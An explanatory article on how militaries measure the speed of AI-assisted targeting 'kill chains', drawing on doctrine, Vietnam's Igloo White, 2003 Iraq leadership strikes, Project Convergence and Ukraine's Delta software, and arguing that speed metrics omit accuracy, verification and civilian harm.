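# Military AI and the Kill Chain: How Faster Targeting Is Measured and What Critics Say the Measures Leave Out

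## What a kill chain is and how its speed is measured

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. US forces use six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes "kill chain" as the colloquial name for this process, and applies the same steps to actions that need not kill anyone, such as an airdrop or an information operation. A kill web spreads these steps across a network, so that any of several sensors can send target information to any of several headquarters and weapons.

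Armed forces have used artificial intelligence in this sequence since at least the late 2010s, and they describe its success mostly in numbers, such as minutes saved, targets per day, and staff no longer needed. Some of these numbers measure how long the whole chain takes, some measure how long one step takes, and others do not measure time.

### One target, six steps

Suppose a surveillance drone spots a truck carrying a missile launcher out of a wood. The steps and division of labour in this invented example come from the Air Force publication and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services.

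Finding starts before the drone takes off. Intelligence staff work out where launchers are likely to appear and write a collection plan, which the sensor crews and the analysts reading their feeds follow. At first the truck is only an "emerging target", a detection that deserves a closer look. The analysts may send it forward for quick action, hand it to the people planning later strikes, keep watching, or drop it. If it turns out not to be a target, they can add it to the no-strike list.

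To fix the launcher, analysts turn more sensors on it and compare the results. They need a position accurate enough for a weapon and a positive identification, which is a judgement from observed characteristics that the object is what they think it is. They also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed, because that determines how fast everyone else must work. A commander may have to reassign a sensor from another job.

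Sensor operators then track the truck from the fix until someone has determined the effect of the strike. Tracking adds little time because it runs alongside the other steps. If the truck disappears under trees, the operators go back to the fix step and perhaps to the find step.

The fourth step, called "target", covers the decision whether and how to attack. For an air strike, the work happens mainly in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign. Operations staff validate the launcher by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of forbidden and restricted targets. Targeteers, specialists in analysing targets, choose a weapon for it and estimate the damage to whatever is nearby. Military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement. Other staff make sure that no friendly aircraft or troops are in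 the way. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the attack. The Joint Chiefs warn that this step "can be time-consuming", and the Air Force says it can be the longest of the six.

The law of war requires verification, the check that the target is a military objective and that the information about it is current. Verification has no step of its own but falls partly under "fix" and partly under "target", so the reported speed of either step doesn't by itself show how long verification took.

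In the engage step, the headquarters sends the order to an aircrew. The crew has to receive and understand it, get within range, and release the weapon once the launcher is confirmed as hostile. In the assess step, analysts look for the impact, make a first estimate of the damage and, after a clear miss, may recommend a second attack. Any assessment of harm to civilians comes later, as does fuller battle damage assessment, which can take far longer than the strike. After NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit the sites to tell destroyed Serb vehicles from decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

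Real strikes are less orderly than this. Staff can begin the target step while others are still fixing the position, and an armed drone can carry out nearly the whole sequence by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The launcher is a case of dynamic targeting, in which forces strike targets that they find, or that move, during operations. In deliberate targeting, staff plan strikes in advance on known, usually fixed, targets. This gives them time for target development, which means establishing what a site or person is and why forces may lawfully and usefully attack it. Staff assemble a folder on each target, rank the nominations in a draft list and take it to the commander, who can approve, refuse or change it. The Air Force normally spends 72 to 96 hours preparing each day's orders in this way.

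The two kinds of targeting differ in whether planners had time to put the target into the plan. The Air Force explicitly calls it a mistake to sort them by whether the target can move. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile target, and a building they have watched for days may become a target only when a certain person walks in. The steps are supposed to be the same in substance for both kinds.

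The meaning of any claim that a process has gone from days to minutes therefore depends on which procedure each figure describes. If the figure in days is for deliberate targeting and the figure in minutes is for dynamic targeting, the difference is not evidence that new software made targeting faster, because the two procedures have existed side by side for decades.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

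AI can play two different roles in the kill chain. An AI decision-support system detects, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, is a decision-support system. According to a 2026 description by Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, Maven's models classify objects and give each detection a confidence score, and the system then proposes weapons and courses of action. An officer authorises the strike or sends the file up for further approval. This keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens.

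David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Some weapons are hard to place in either category. Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, which defeats jamming. If a person has picked the target, the drone only steers itself there. Russia's Lancet drones can select targets from preset categories, according to Vision of Humanity, which makes them much closer to autonomous weapons.

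Decision-support software can make targeting faster by shortening the work that leads up to an approval. It can shorten the approval itself only if the person giving it takes less time, and a person with a few seconds per target is still formally in the loop.

### How speed became the goal

Militaries wanted a faster kill chain before they had AI software. In the 1991 Gulf War, US and allied pilots were very successful against fixed targets but largely failed against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, which fired and drove off before anyone could reach them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) traces the later push for speed to that failure. Once fixed sites had become easy to destroy, adversaries kept their forces moving or hidden.

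In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 a force would be able to find, fix, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". Fogleman's four verbs caught on as a slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted in 2000. His goal was mainly coverage, and he did not specify a time in minutes.

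The goal of "single-digit minutes" came from General John Jumper, who headed Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that prepares its combat aircraft. The closest source to his original statement is an Air & Space Forces Magazine report of his talk at an Air Force Association symposium in February 2000. During the Kosovo campaign, U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could turn aside to scan a new spot. Analysts in California read the pictures, and a headquarters in Italy decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft already orbiting nearby. At its fastest, the process took 12 minutes. Jumper's goal covered the time from the order to scan until bombs were on the target. The magazine's 2003 article quotes him more fully: "I would challenge us to do it in single-digit minutes."

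This goal was technically modest, only a few minutes faster than the best existing time. The main ambition was to make the best case routine. Jumper, who remarked that "no target ever died in the collection process", had little patience with intelligence staff who treated a good picture as the end of the job.

The endpoint of the measurement then began to change. By the time Jumper had become chief of staff, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* described his aim as ten minutes or less from when a sensor spots the target until a shooter locks on to it. That interval leaves out the scan before detection and the weapon's flight after the lock. Jumper said in the same magazine's *War and Transformation* that the service was now striking fleeting targets "in minutes, not hours or days". An Air Force colonel later claimed single-digit minutes, with one minute in prospect, in Aviation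 Week's *Kill chain timeline now down to 'single digit minutes'*, citing experience in Iraq and recent tests. These may all be fair descriptions of real progress, but they do not share the same start and end points, so they cannot be used to plot a trend.

The military case for speed is still serious. A launcher that escapes can fire at troops or a city. A shorter chain can also mean that less changes between the last look at a target and the impact. But the Air Force warns in its doctrine that compressing the decision adds risk because it leaves less time for detailed coordination. Under the doctrine, a commander must weigh risks including harm to non-combatants, friendly fire and a poorly suited weapon against the danger of letting the target go.

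### The measures in use

Four measures turn up again and again. Only the first is a time.

| Measure | Where the clock or count starts | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-to-shooter time | A sensor detects the target (in Jumper's version of 2000, the order to scan) | A weapon fires; in some claims, only the order to fire, and in others the lock-on or the impact |
| Throughput | The beginning of a chosen period, such as an hour or a day | The end of that period; the items may be nominations, approvals or strikes |
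| Staffing ratio | The people an earlier operation needed for a given targeting output | The people needed for the same output now |
| Number of systems merged | The separate programs, feeds or aircraft in use before a change | Those that remain, or the number now feeding one screen |

Besides having movable start and end points, sensor-to-shooter time leaves out work done before the clock starts. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs recommend doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. In the Kosovo campaign, where more than a dozen nations voted on targets, approval took 14 days on average. Had the allies approved whole classes of target beforehand, the time from sensor to shooter would have dropped sharply without anyone working faster on the day. Advance approval can be sensible, but it means that a short measured time may depend on a decision made weeks earlier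 by people who never saw the specific target.

A staffing ratio is meaningful only if both groups produce the same output. The best-known example, the claim that 20 people using Maven could do the work of 2,000, compares an exercise with a war, so its reliability depends on how similar the work was. The ratio also depends on who is counted, since a headcount may leave out people elsewhere who maintain the software, prepare its data or collect the intelligence.

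The number of systems merged is the least direct measure of a kill chain's speed. It is a reasonable thing to count, because much of the delay arises where one organisation hands over to another. Jumper called the specialised career fields "stovepipes", and at a later National Academies workshop he complained of a chain that ran at the speed of "ownership negotiations". In 2002 the Air Force tested software that combined data from several kinds of reconnaissance aircraft into one picture, and it hoped to replace two or three of those aircraft types with a single one. The software still needed more work before the Air Force could field it, and the number of aircraft types replaced would not show how long a strike takes.

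### Thirty times faster, or twice

The most common error with the first measure is to mistake the speed of one step for the speed of the whole chain. To see the difference, we can assign a time to each step in the invented launcher example. Four steps count toward the total, because tracking runs in parallel and assessment comes after the clock has stopped.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
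| Find | 1 min | 1 min |
| Fix | 3 min | 3 min |
| Target | 10 min | 20 sec |
| Engage | 6 min | 6 min |
| Total | 20 min | 10 min 20 sec |

New software cuts the target step from ten minutes to 20 seconds. A press release could truthfully report that the step is 30 times faster, but the chain as a whole is about 1.9 times faster and would still miss Jumper's goal of single-digit minutes.

The general rule is called Amdahl's law in computing. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is one half and *s* is 30, which gives 1.94. Even if the software took no time, the process would be only twice as fast, because the other ten minutes would remain.

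Most of those ten minutes are spent waiting for an aircraft to reach the target. Major General Daniel Leaf, who directed operational requirements for the Air Force, said in 2003 that if an aircraft is 20 minutes from the target, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain. This is one reason Jumper pushed to arm the Predator drone, which could already be overhead. In the invented case, an armed drone that cut the engage step from six minutes to one would shorten the original chain to 15 minutes without any change to the target step. Adding the new software would bring the total down to 5 minutes 20 seconds.

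Leaf also gave a good example of a claim about a single step. On a training flight with British Harriers, directing the pilots to a target by radio took about ten minutes. On a similar flight, F-16 pilots with a simple data link saw the target and attacked it in less than one minute. The gain was surely real, because the link gave the pilots the location directly, while the Harrier pilots had to work from landmark to landmark. But this was one flight of each kind, with different aircraft and crews, and the times didn't include searching for the target or deciding to attack it.

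### More targets without a faster chain

Throughput can rise even when each target takes as long as before. In the original 20-minute chain, one team that handles each target from start to finish completes three an hour. If each step has its own team, a new target can enter the chain while the last one is still moving through it. The ten-minute target step then limits the chain to six an hour, double the original output, though each target still takes 20 minutes. Ten complete teams working in parallel would also take 20 minutes per target but complete 30 an hour, with ten targets in progress at any moment.

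In its deliberate planning, the Air Force has long issued a new set of orders every day, although each set takes three to four days to prepare. It can do this because about five sets are in progress at once, at different stages. How often it issues orders therefore doesn't show how long each set takes to prepare.

Vision of Humanity correctly converts a US military objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour into one every 3.6 seconds. That figure is the interval between decisions, which is easily mistaken for the time spent on each. A single officer making all 1,000 decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each, but 167 officers working in parallel could spend ten minutes on each and reach about the same rate. The rate alone doesn't show how many people are deciding, which anyone worried about the quality of the decisions would need to know.

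### What else there is to count

None of the four measures registers whether the strike hit the right thing. The chain itself generates material for others that would.

Correct identification is the share of struck objects that turn out to be what the file described. Measuring it requires reliable confirmation of what was hit, which is slow and sometimes impossible to get, as the vehicle count in Kosovo showed. Time spent on verification is much easier to record. Suppose four of the ten minutes in the old target step were spent checking what the launcher was and who was near it. If the step shrinks to 20 seconds, the checking has either become very fast, moved to before the clock started, continued in parallel, or stopped. The total of 10 minutes 20 seconds doesn't show which of these happened.

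A rejection rate would measure the share of nominations that reviewers refuse. Commanders already approve, refuse or amend target lists, so the raw numbers should exist wherever staff record those decisions. The rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because a rate near zero could mean that the nominations are excellent or that reviewers approve everything with little scrutiny.

US targeteers estimate collateral damage before a strike, and doctrine provides for assessing it afterwards, so in principle a force could publish both figures and show how far civilian harm differed from the forecast. The number of errors also depends on how many strikes a force makes. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong place, a force making 100 strikes a day makes one such error daily, and a force making 1,000 makes ten. A force that makes ten times as many strikes must cut its error rate to a tenth to keep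 the daily number of errors the same.

Forces may not keep such records in a useful form. Mark Odom, a retired US Army brigadier general, reports in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that divisions in large command exercises routinely abandon their deliberate plan on the day and strike dynamically. The divisions do not separate battle damage assessments for the two kinds of targeting, so they do not know which process produced their results.

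## Counting strikes before AI: Vietnam's sensor barrier and Iraq in 2003

Before they had today's AI software, US forces tried an automated kill chain in Vietnam and a much faster one in Iraq. They judged success in Vietnam mainly by the number of trucks destroyed, and in Iraq they praised the short time between receiving a tip and dropping a bomb. Historians and investigators later checked both claims against what the strikes had achieved.

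### Igloo White

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop troops and supplies from reaching the South. The Jasons, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors. The part that survived, Igloo White, covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through southern Laos, from late 1967 to about the end of 1972.

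Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the sensor barrier worked. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors in strings along known roads. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the weak signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers there matched each signal to a stored map, and analysts used the sequence of signals to work out a convoy's direction and speed. A truck that took 80 seconds to travel between two sensors 400 metres apart, for example, was moving at five metres a second and would be 1.5 kilometres further on in five minutes, unless it stopped or turned off.

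*We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996), describes how a convoy appeared on the centre's screens as a moving white "worm". Staff radioed coordinates to F-4 jets, whose computers steered them to a square on the map. The central computers could also control the release of the bombs, and usually no American saw the target. Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensors for the Air Force staff, told reporters in 1971 that the aircraft were bombing a zone because the sensors could not locate each truck precisely.

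The sources all give a time of about five minutes, but they differ on what it covers. Edwards applies it to the whole process, until the worm vanished. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports only that strike aircraft might be on the scene within five minutes. A general who inspected the centre in the winter of 1970–71 applied the figure to locating and tracking the vehicles. None of the three versions includes a check of what the bombs had hit.

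General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam and was by then the Army's chief of staff, forecast in October 1969 that "no more than ten years" separated the rest of the Army from the automated battlefield, as The Texas Observer (1969) reported. He expected data links, computers and automated fire control to let the Army locate, track and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously", and the first round to kill almost every time. His forecast left out only the assessment step of the kill chain, which would hardly matter if the first round were so reliable. He had been less confident about McNamara's barrier, which he called "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical" in his memoirs.

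### How the Air Force counted trucks

Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in charge of the bombing, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, gives a total of 46,000 for four dry seasons, which leaves about 10,000 for 1971–72. Edwards's figure of more than 35,000 matches the total for the first three seasons. He credits all of those trucks to Igloo White, but the published totals don't separate trucks found by Igloo White's sensors from those that aircrews found for themselves. AC-130 gunships, the most effective aircraft against trucks, carried their own sensors and found most of their own targets.

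The count relied largely on what aircrews claimed after attacking at night, often over forest. Analysts had little besides tallies of explosions to verify the damage. A fire on the ground might be a burning truck or a fuel drum. An empty screen in Thailand was no better as evidence, because a truck would also disappear from it if the driver turned onto an unknown side road. The category "destroyed or damaged" also allowed the same truck to be counted more than once, since mechanics could repair a damaged truck and another crew could then hit it.

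Daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found the wrecks. Officials said the enemy dragged them into the jungle before morning, an explanation Edwards calls "pure delusion" in many cases. The North Vietnamese also learned to set off the sensors with recorded truck noises and buckets of urine, so some of the bombs fell on empty forest.

Few people in the US government accepted the totals as reported. Staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted them by about 30 percent. They added that the latest annual claim greatly exceeded the US embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. For 1970–71, the 30 percent discount leaves 14,000 trucks and the 75 percent discount leaves 5,000. The Air Force's own stricter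 criteria removed only 1,500 trucks from the total.

Neither discount was based on measurement, and Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the larger one arbitrary. It also reports a partial defence by the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed. Nalty agrees that estimated imports tended to keep pace with the claims, but his numbers don't support the totals very well. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all, while the claims up to the spring of 1971 totalled about 36,000. Older trucks and new deliveries in 1971 could account for part of the gap, and double counting and error probably account for much of the rest.

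The doubts were greatest about Commando Bolt, the Air Force's name for strikes guided directly by the sensors. Nalty quotes General Alton Slay as saying of these strikes, "I don't think that anyone can prove that we killed a single truck." The sensors did detect tens of thousands of trucks, and even the Marines, who disliked the barrier, found them effective in the defence of their base at Khe Sanh.

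### Trucks destroyed and supplies delivered

The bombing was meant to cut supplies enough to disrupt North Vietnam's plans in the South. Edwards reports an official claim that the bombing had destroyed up to 90 percent of the equipment sent down the trail. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office analysing the war, estimated that more than two thirds of the cargo got through. Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, thought air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics.

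In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, some of which had come down the trail undetected. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force commander in the Pacific, asked how his forces had missed so much. His analyst C. V. Sturdevant answered that the sensors covered only the roads US intelligence knew about. The full network may have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails and 1,000 miles of pipeline.

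Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, later defended the campaign. He calculated that the amount of cargo getting through fell sharply after 1970, and suggested that North Vietnam might have invaded when it did because its stocks in the South were running down. Nalty takes this argument seriously but concludes that the bombing did little more than inconvenience North Vietnam, which could wait to fight until enough supplies had arrived.

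Even by the lower of two estimates, the barrier cost many times the value of the trucks claimed destroyed. Edwards puts the cost near $1 billion a year, or roughly $100,000 for each truck claimed, while a truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand dollars at most. Nalty gives lower figures: slightly over $2 billion to set up the system and adapt weapons and aircraft for it, plus about $200 million a year to run it. He also counts fewer aircraft lost in the four dry seasons, more than 150 compared with Edwards's 300 to 400.

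### The strike of 7 April 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US aircraft had satellite-guided bombs that could land within metres of a chosen point. The headquarters running the air war had a time-critical targeting cell to handle fleeting targets. According to a later claim, 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match that cell's work.

The cell handled the "target" step for these strikes, often starting from little more than a report of a time and place. A computer model helped staff estimate the danger to civilians, and US Central Command, which ran the war, made the decision. Lawyers still reviewed these strikes, but much faster than planned ones. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then a senior operations officer on the Joint Staff, said at the time that such targets had to fit criteria worked out in advance.

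On 7 April US intelligence reported that Saddam Hussein, and perhaps one or both of his sons, were meeting at a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad. A B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on it. According to McChrystal, 45 minutes passed between the word that leaders might have entered the building and the bombs hitting it. *Off Target*, a study of civilian casualties (Human Rights Watch, 2003), shows that the 12 minutes often given for the strike covers only the bomber's flight. That leaves about 33 minutes for the work on the ground.

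A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the time pressure had led to an inadequate estimate of civilian harm. The bombs destroyed three houses and killed about 18 civilians. A resident whose house stood behind the crater said there was no sign that Saddam or anyone from his government had been there. McChrystal conceded that the damage assessment so far consisted of "essentially a hole in the ground". In May Vice President Dick Cheney still thought the strike had killed Saddam, but US soldiers captured him alive on 13 December.

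### Fifty attempts

Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes on Iraqi leaders on the ground.

| Strike in 2003 | Intended target | Civilians killed | What became of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March, farm at al-Dura, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 | Captured in December |
| 5 April, al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid, commander in the south | 17 | Captured in August |
| 7 April, al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | About 18 | Captured in December |
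| About 8 April, al-Karrada, Baghdad | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | 6 | Captured about a week later |

These deaths add up to the 42 that Human Rights Watch reports. The broadcaster VOA's coverage of the study gave a figure of nearly 100. The difference probably comes from attacks at al-Shatra and al-Rashidiyya, which killed 49 more people. The investigators suspected that these attacks were also aimed at leaders but could not confirm it.

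The Air Force listed 50 leadership strikes in a statistical summary of 30 April 2003. Human Rights Watch (2006) later wrote of "more than 50", but the lower figure is better sourced. None of the 50 killed its intended target. The Air Force summary also lists 102 urgent attacks on weapons of mass destruction. US inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons after the war, so many of those strikes probably rested on wrong intelligence too.

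*Off Target* attributes the failures mainly to poor location data. US intelligence tracked some leaders through their Thuraya satellite phones, which reported their position. According to the manufacturer, that position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres. Half of the bombs dropped on al-Mansur could be expected to land within 13 metres of the aim point, a circle of about 530 square metres. The area of uncertainty about the phone was almost 60 times larger. The phones also worked only outdoors with a clear view of the sky, and locating a phone did not establish who was holding it.

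The Pentagon replied that other sources supported the phone data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. It reportedly had a human source for al-Mansur, but that source was wrong. A Pentagon official also told VOA that killing leaders could shorten a war and that civilian casualties in Iraq had been lower than expected. Both points deserve some weight, since Human Rights Watch accepted that the law of war permits attacks on military leaders and found that most of the bombing had done civilians little harm. Central Command had estimated the risk to civilians for all its planned targets many months before the war, but it did not adequately estimate that risk for all the leadership strikes.

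The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of haste, because the targets also differed. Planned targets were mostly fixed military and government sites in known locations, while the leaders moved and hid, often in crowded neighbourhoods.

### When the count replaces the goal

The popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They work to raise the number, and it becomes a poorer guide to the goal it was meant to represent. The best-known military example is the body count in South Vietnam. US commanders had no moving front line to follow, so they judged progress partly by enemy dead, which gave units a reason to exaggerate the count and to record dead civilians as fighters.

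The truck count gave aircrews a similar reason to exaggerate. Trucks were also a poor target, so even an accurate count would have been a bad guide to how close North Vietnam was to giving up. Nalty points out that North Vietnam's allies paid for replacements, and that drivers abandoned their trucks under attack so that their skills would not be lost. Losing soldiers hurt North Vietnam more directly, but the campaign put comparable emphasis on killing them only briefly, near its end.

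It is less certain that the count caused this choice of target. Trucks are noisy and keep to roads, so they were also the easiest targets for the sensors to detect. Edwards describes Igloo White as a "closed system", a phrase he takes from a study of McNamara's budgeting methods. The system produced statistics that justified it, but independent observers saw something quite different on the ground.

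Iraq fits Goodhart's law less well, because there is no evidence that anyone ordered a strike to improve a statistic. The military could announce immediately how quickly it had struck, while finding out who had died took weeks or months. The Air Force also had no measure of success to accompany its measure of speed. In August 2003 its own analysts, reviewing similar strikes in Afghanistan, found "no mechanism to measure performance" of the process and recommended studying how far technology was driving doctrine.

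### Would better sensors have been enough?

Defenders of fast targeting can reply, with good reason, that both failures came from weak sensors or bad intelligence, which better technology might fix. The foreword to Nalty's history cautions that what fails on one battlefield "may succeed years later on another". Human Rights Watch itself suggested armed Predator drones as an alternative for strikes on leaders, because their crews could see the target during the attack. It also relayed a Central Command official's request for smaller bombs. With a live picture of the house in al-Mansur, the cell might have called off the strike.

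But the reply is also an admission that the information was too poor for the speed at which commanders were using it. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher, told RFE/RL (2003) that the military should get better intelligence for such strikes or not conduct them. Waiting for better intelligence would have meant missing some strikes, since a meeting can break up within the hour, but judging by the record of 2003, those strikes would have hit the wrong people.

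Better sensors also help little if a force can't tell whether its strikes are working. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that battle damage assessment in Iraq was "broken" because it could not keep up with the pace of operations. Commanders therefore kept ordering strikes on Iraqi leaders throughout major combat without learning that the earlier ones had failed. A faster targeting cell with better sensors would have given the same assessors more strikes to check.

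## Timed trials: claims of cutting minutes to seconds

In September 2020, US Army officials claimed that artificial intelligence had cut their sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in a demonstration in the Arizona desert. Ukraine has since made similar claims about combat, where the enemy jams the network and fires back.

### From satellite to gun at Yuma

In Project Convergence, a new series of trials, the Army tested its future weapons and software together. The first round ended with live firing at Yuma Proving Ground, in a scenario set in 2035. C4ISRNET (2020), a military technology news site, described one engagement from start to finish.

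Satellites in low orbit photographed the battleground and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. There an AI program called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets. The station sent the locations to Yuma, where they appeared on a digital map of friendly and enemy forces. A second program, FIRESTORM, assessed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and other threats, and recommended which weapon should fire. It also prevented two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators normally did by phone. An operator approved the choice with a few clicks, and a long-range cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

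Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the demonstrations, stressed that a human had said, "Yes, we want to shoot at that target." C4ISRNET's account does not mention a legal review or an estimate of civilian harm, which take up part of the target step in real operations.

The officials measured from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, used a later end point. According to Breaking Defense, he said before the autumn demonstrations that the Army had had "some success" in getting from satellite to shots fired in less than 20 seconds. Neither measure includes the shell's flight, which C4ISRNET says took longer than everything from identifying the target to sending the order. For example, a shell averaging 500 metres a second would need 80 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. Measured to impact, the old process would then take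 21 minutes 20 seconds and the new one 1 minute 40 seconds. The new process would still be much faster, but by about 13 times rather than 60.

Developers told Fox News that the time had fallen from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds in some cases, which compares a slow example of the old process with a fast example of the new one. The speed also depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays. Stars and Stripes described the Army's aim more loosely, and probably more safely, as going from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

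The trials took place under favourable conditions. In the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, officials said they would use two sensors, two shooters and two targets at a time. If each shooter takes one target, there are only two ways to pair them. With ten of each there are more than 3.6 million, and software should have its greatest advantage over people on a telephone at that scale. Even under these favourable conditions, Roque (2020), who watched for the defence publisher Janes, reported multiple misfires. Murray acknowledged that these were "very immature technologies" and that programmers were rewriting the code every night. He also expected a real enemy to restrict the bandwidth the whole chain relied on.

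Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. They could hardly do that within 20 seconds unless the drone was already overhead, so the fastest times probably came from engagements without this check.

The Army showed in a demonstration that it could connect these machines, but by May 2026 it did not normally fight that way. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll told the Senate that month that Ukraine's Delta software joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that "ours does not."

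### One minute, from several baselines

Before Delta became standard, Ukrainian gunners relied on smaller programs. The best known is GIS Arta, which assigns targets to nearby guns and is usually credited with cutting a 20-minute process to about one minute. Asia Times describes the 20 minutes as the typical time for programming coordinates, which is only part of the kill chain.

Cooper, in *….and now something entirely different…*, credits another program, Kropyva, with the same one-minute result. But he says it made engaging an unplanned target three times faster, which implies a baseline of about three minutes. In Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*, a NATO official said Ukrainian crews could prepare a Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch crews needed 20 minutes. This compares how quickly different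 armies prepare a gun and leaves out the search for a target. Writers have called both GIS Arta and Kropyva an Uber for artillery, which makes it easy to attribute one program's figure to the other.

Speed also protects the guns. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* reports that Ukrainian batteries using GIS Arta can set up, fire and leave within minutes instead of hours, before Russian artillery can hit back. That is a good reason to want the software, but the time a gun spends in position is a different measure from the time a target takes to pass through the kill chain.

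The software's contribution to any particular victory is harder to determine. In May 2022 Ukrainian forces destroyed a Russian column crossing the Siverskyi Donets river, and Russia lost an estimated 73 armoured vehicles and about 1,500 personnel. In Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, one of GIS Arta's developers confirmed that the program had assigned targets there but added, "we cannot say that only this was used".

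### What Delta's two minutes cover

Delta began as a shared digital map, which volunteers created to replace a chain of radio calls so slow that targets were often gone before the artillery could fire. It now combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and reports from the front.

*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes the targeting process used by Ukraine's forces, based on an assignment with the US-led group that assists them. An AI program called Avengers detects a probable vehicle in one crew's video. A person reviews the detection, classifies the object and publishes it on a map with its coordinates, time and imagery. Another unit can then attack it at once if the local commander has already delegated the authority to do so.

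Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, gave the most dramatic figure, telling Business Insider that a process that might once have taken as much as 72 hours now took around two minutes. That interval ends when Delta relays the data to a unit that can strike, as Epstein (2025) makes clear despite the title, *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*. A small attack drone then needs at least three minutes to reach the target, so a very fast drone attack takes about five minutes by Myronenko's numbers. A howitzer crew that is ready can fire within a few minutes, while long-range drones and missiles may need 30 minutes or several hours of preparation.

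*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times article by Méheut and Konovalova (2026), reports a more useful figure from a battalion chief of staff. In his experience, the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds fell from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. It is more useful because he used the system in combat and measured to a physical event, the first rounds. It is still one officer's estimate, and it concerns artillery. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, published the same day, applied this figure to drones.

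| Claim | Before | After | What the clock covers | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, C4ISRNET | 20 min | 20 sec | Data collection to order | 60 |
| Kropyva, Cooper | About 3 min | 1 min | Engaging an unplanned target | 3 |
| Howitzer, NATO official | 20 min (other armies) | 50 sec | Preparing to fire | 24 |
| Delta, Myronenko | Up to 72 hours | About 2 min | Detection to relay of data | Up to 2,160 |
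| Delta, battalion officer | At least 20 min | 3–5 min | Report to first rounds | At least 4 to 7 |

The two Delta figures can both be true. In Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, Ukraine's 8th Corps explained the three-day delay. A unit had to write a target report, pass it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, which sometimes took three days. A Delta module called Target Hub removed the report and immediately showed which units could strike. Most of that gain came from changing the procedure. Some of the time removed was surely waste, but some may have been a senior officer's review of the target, and we can't tell from the duration alone whether anyone replaced that review.

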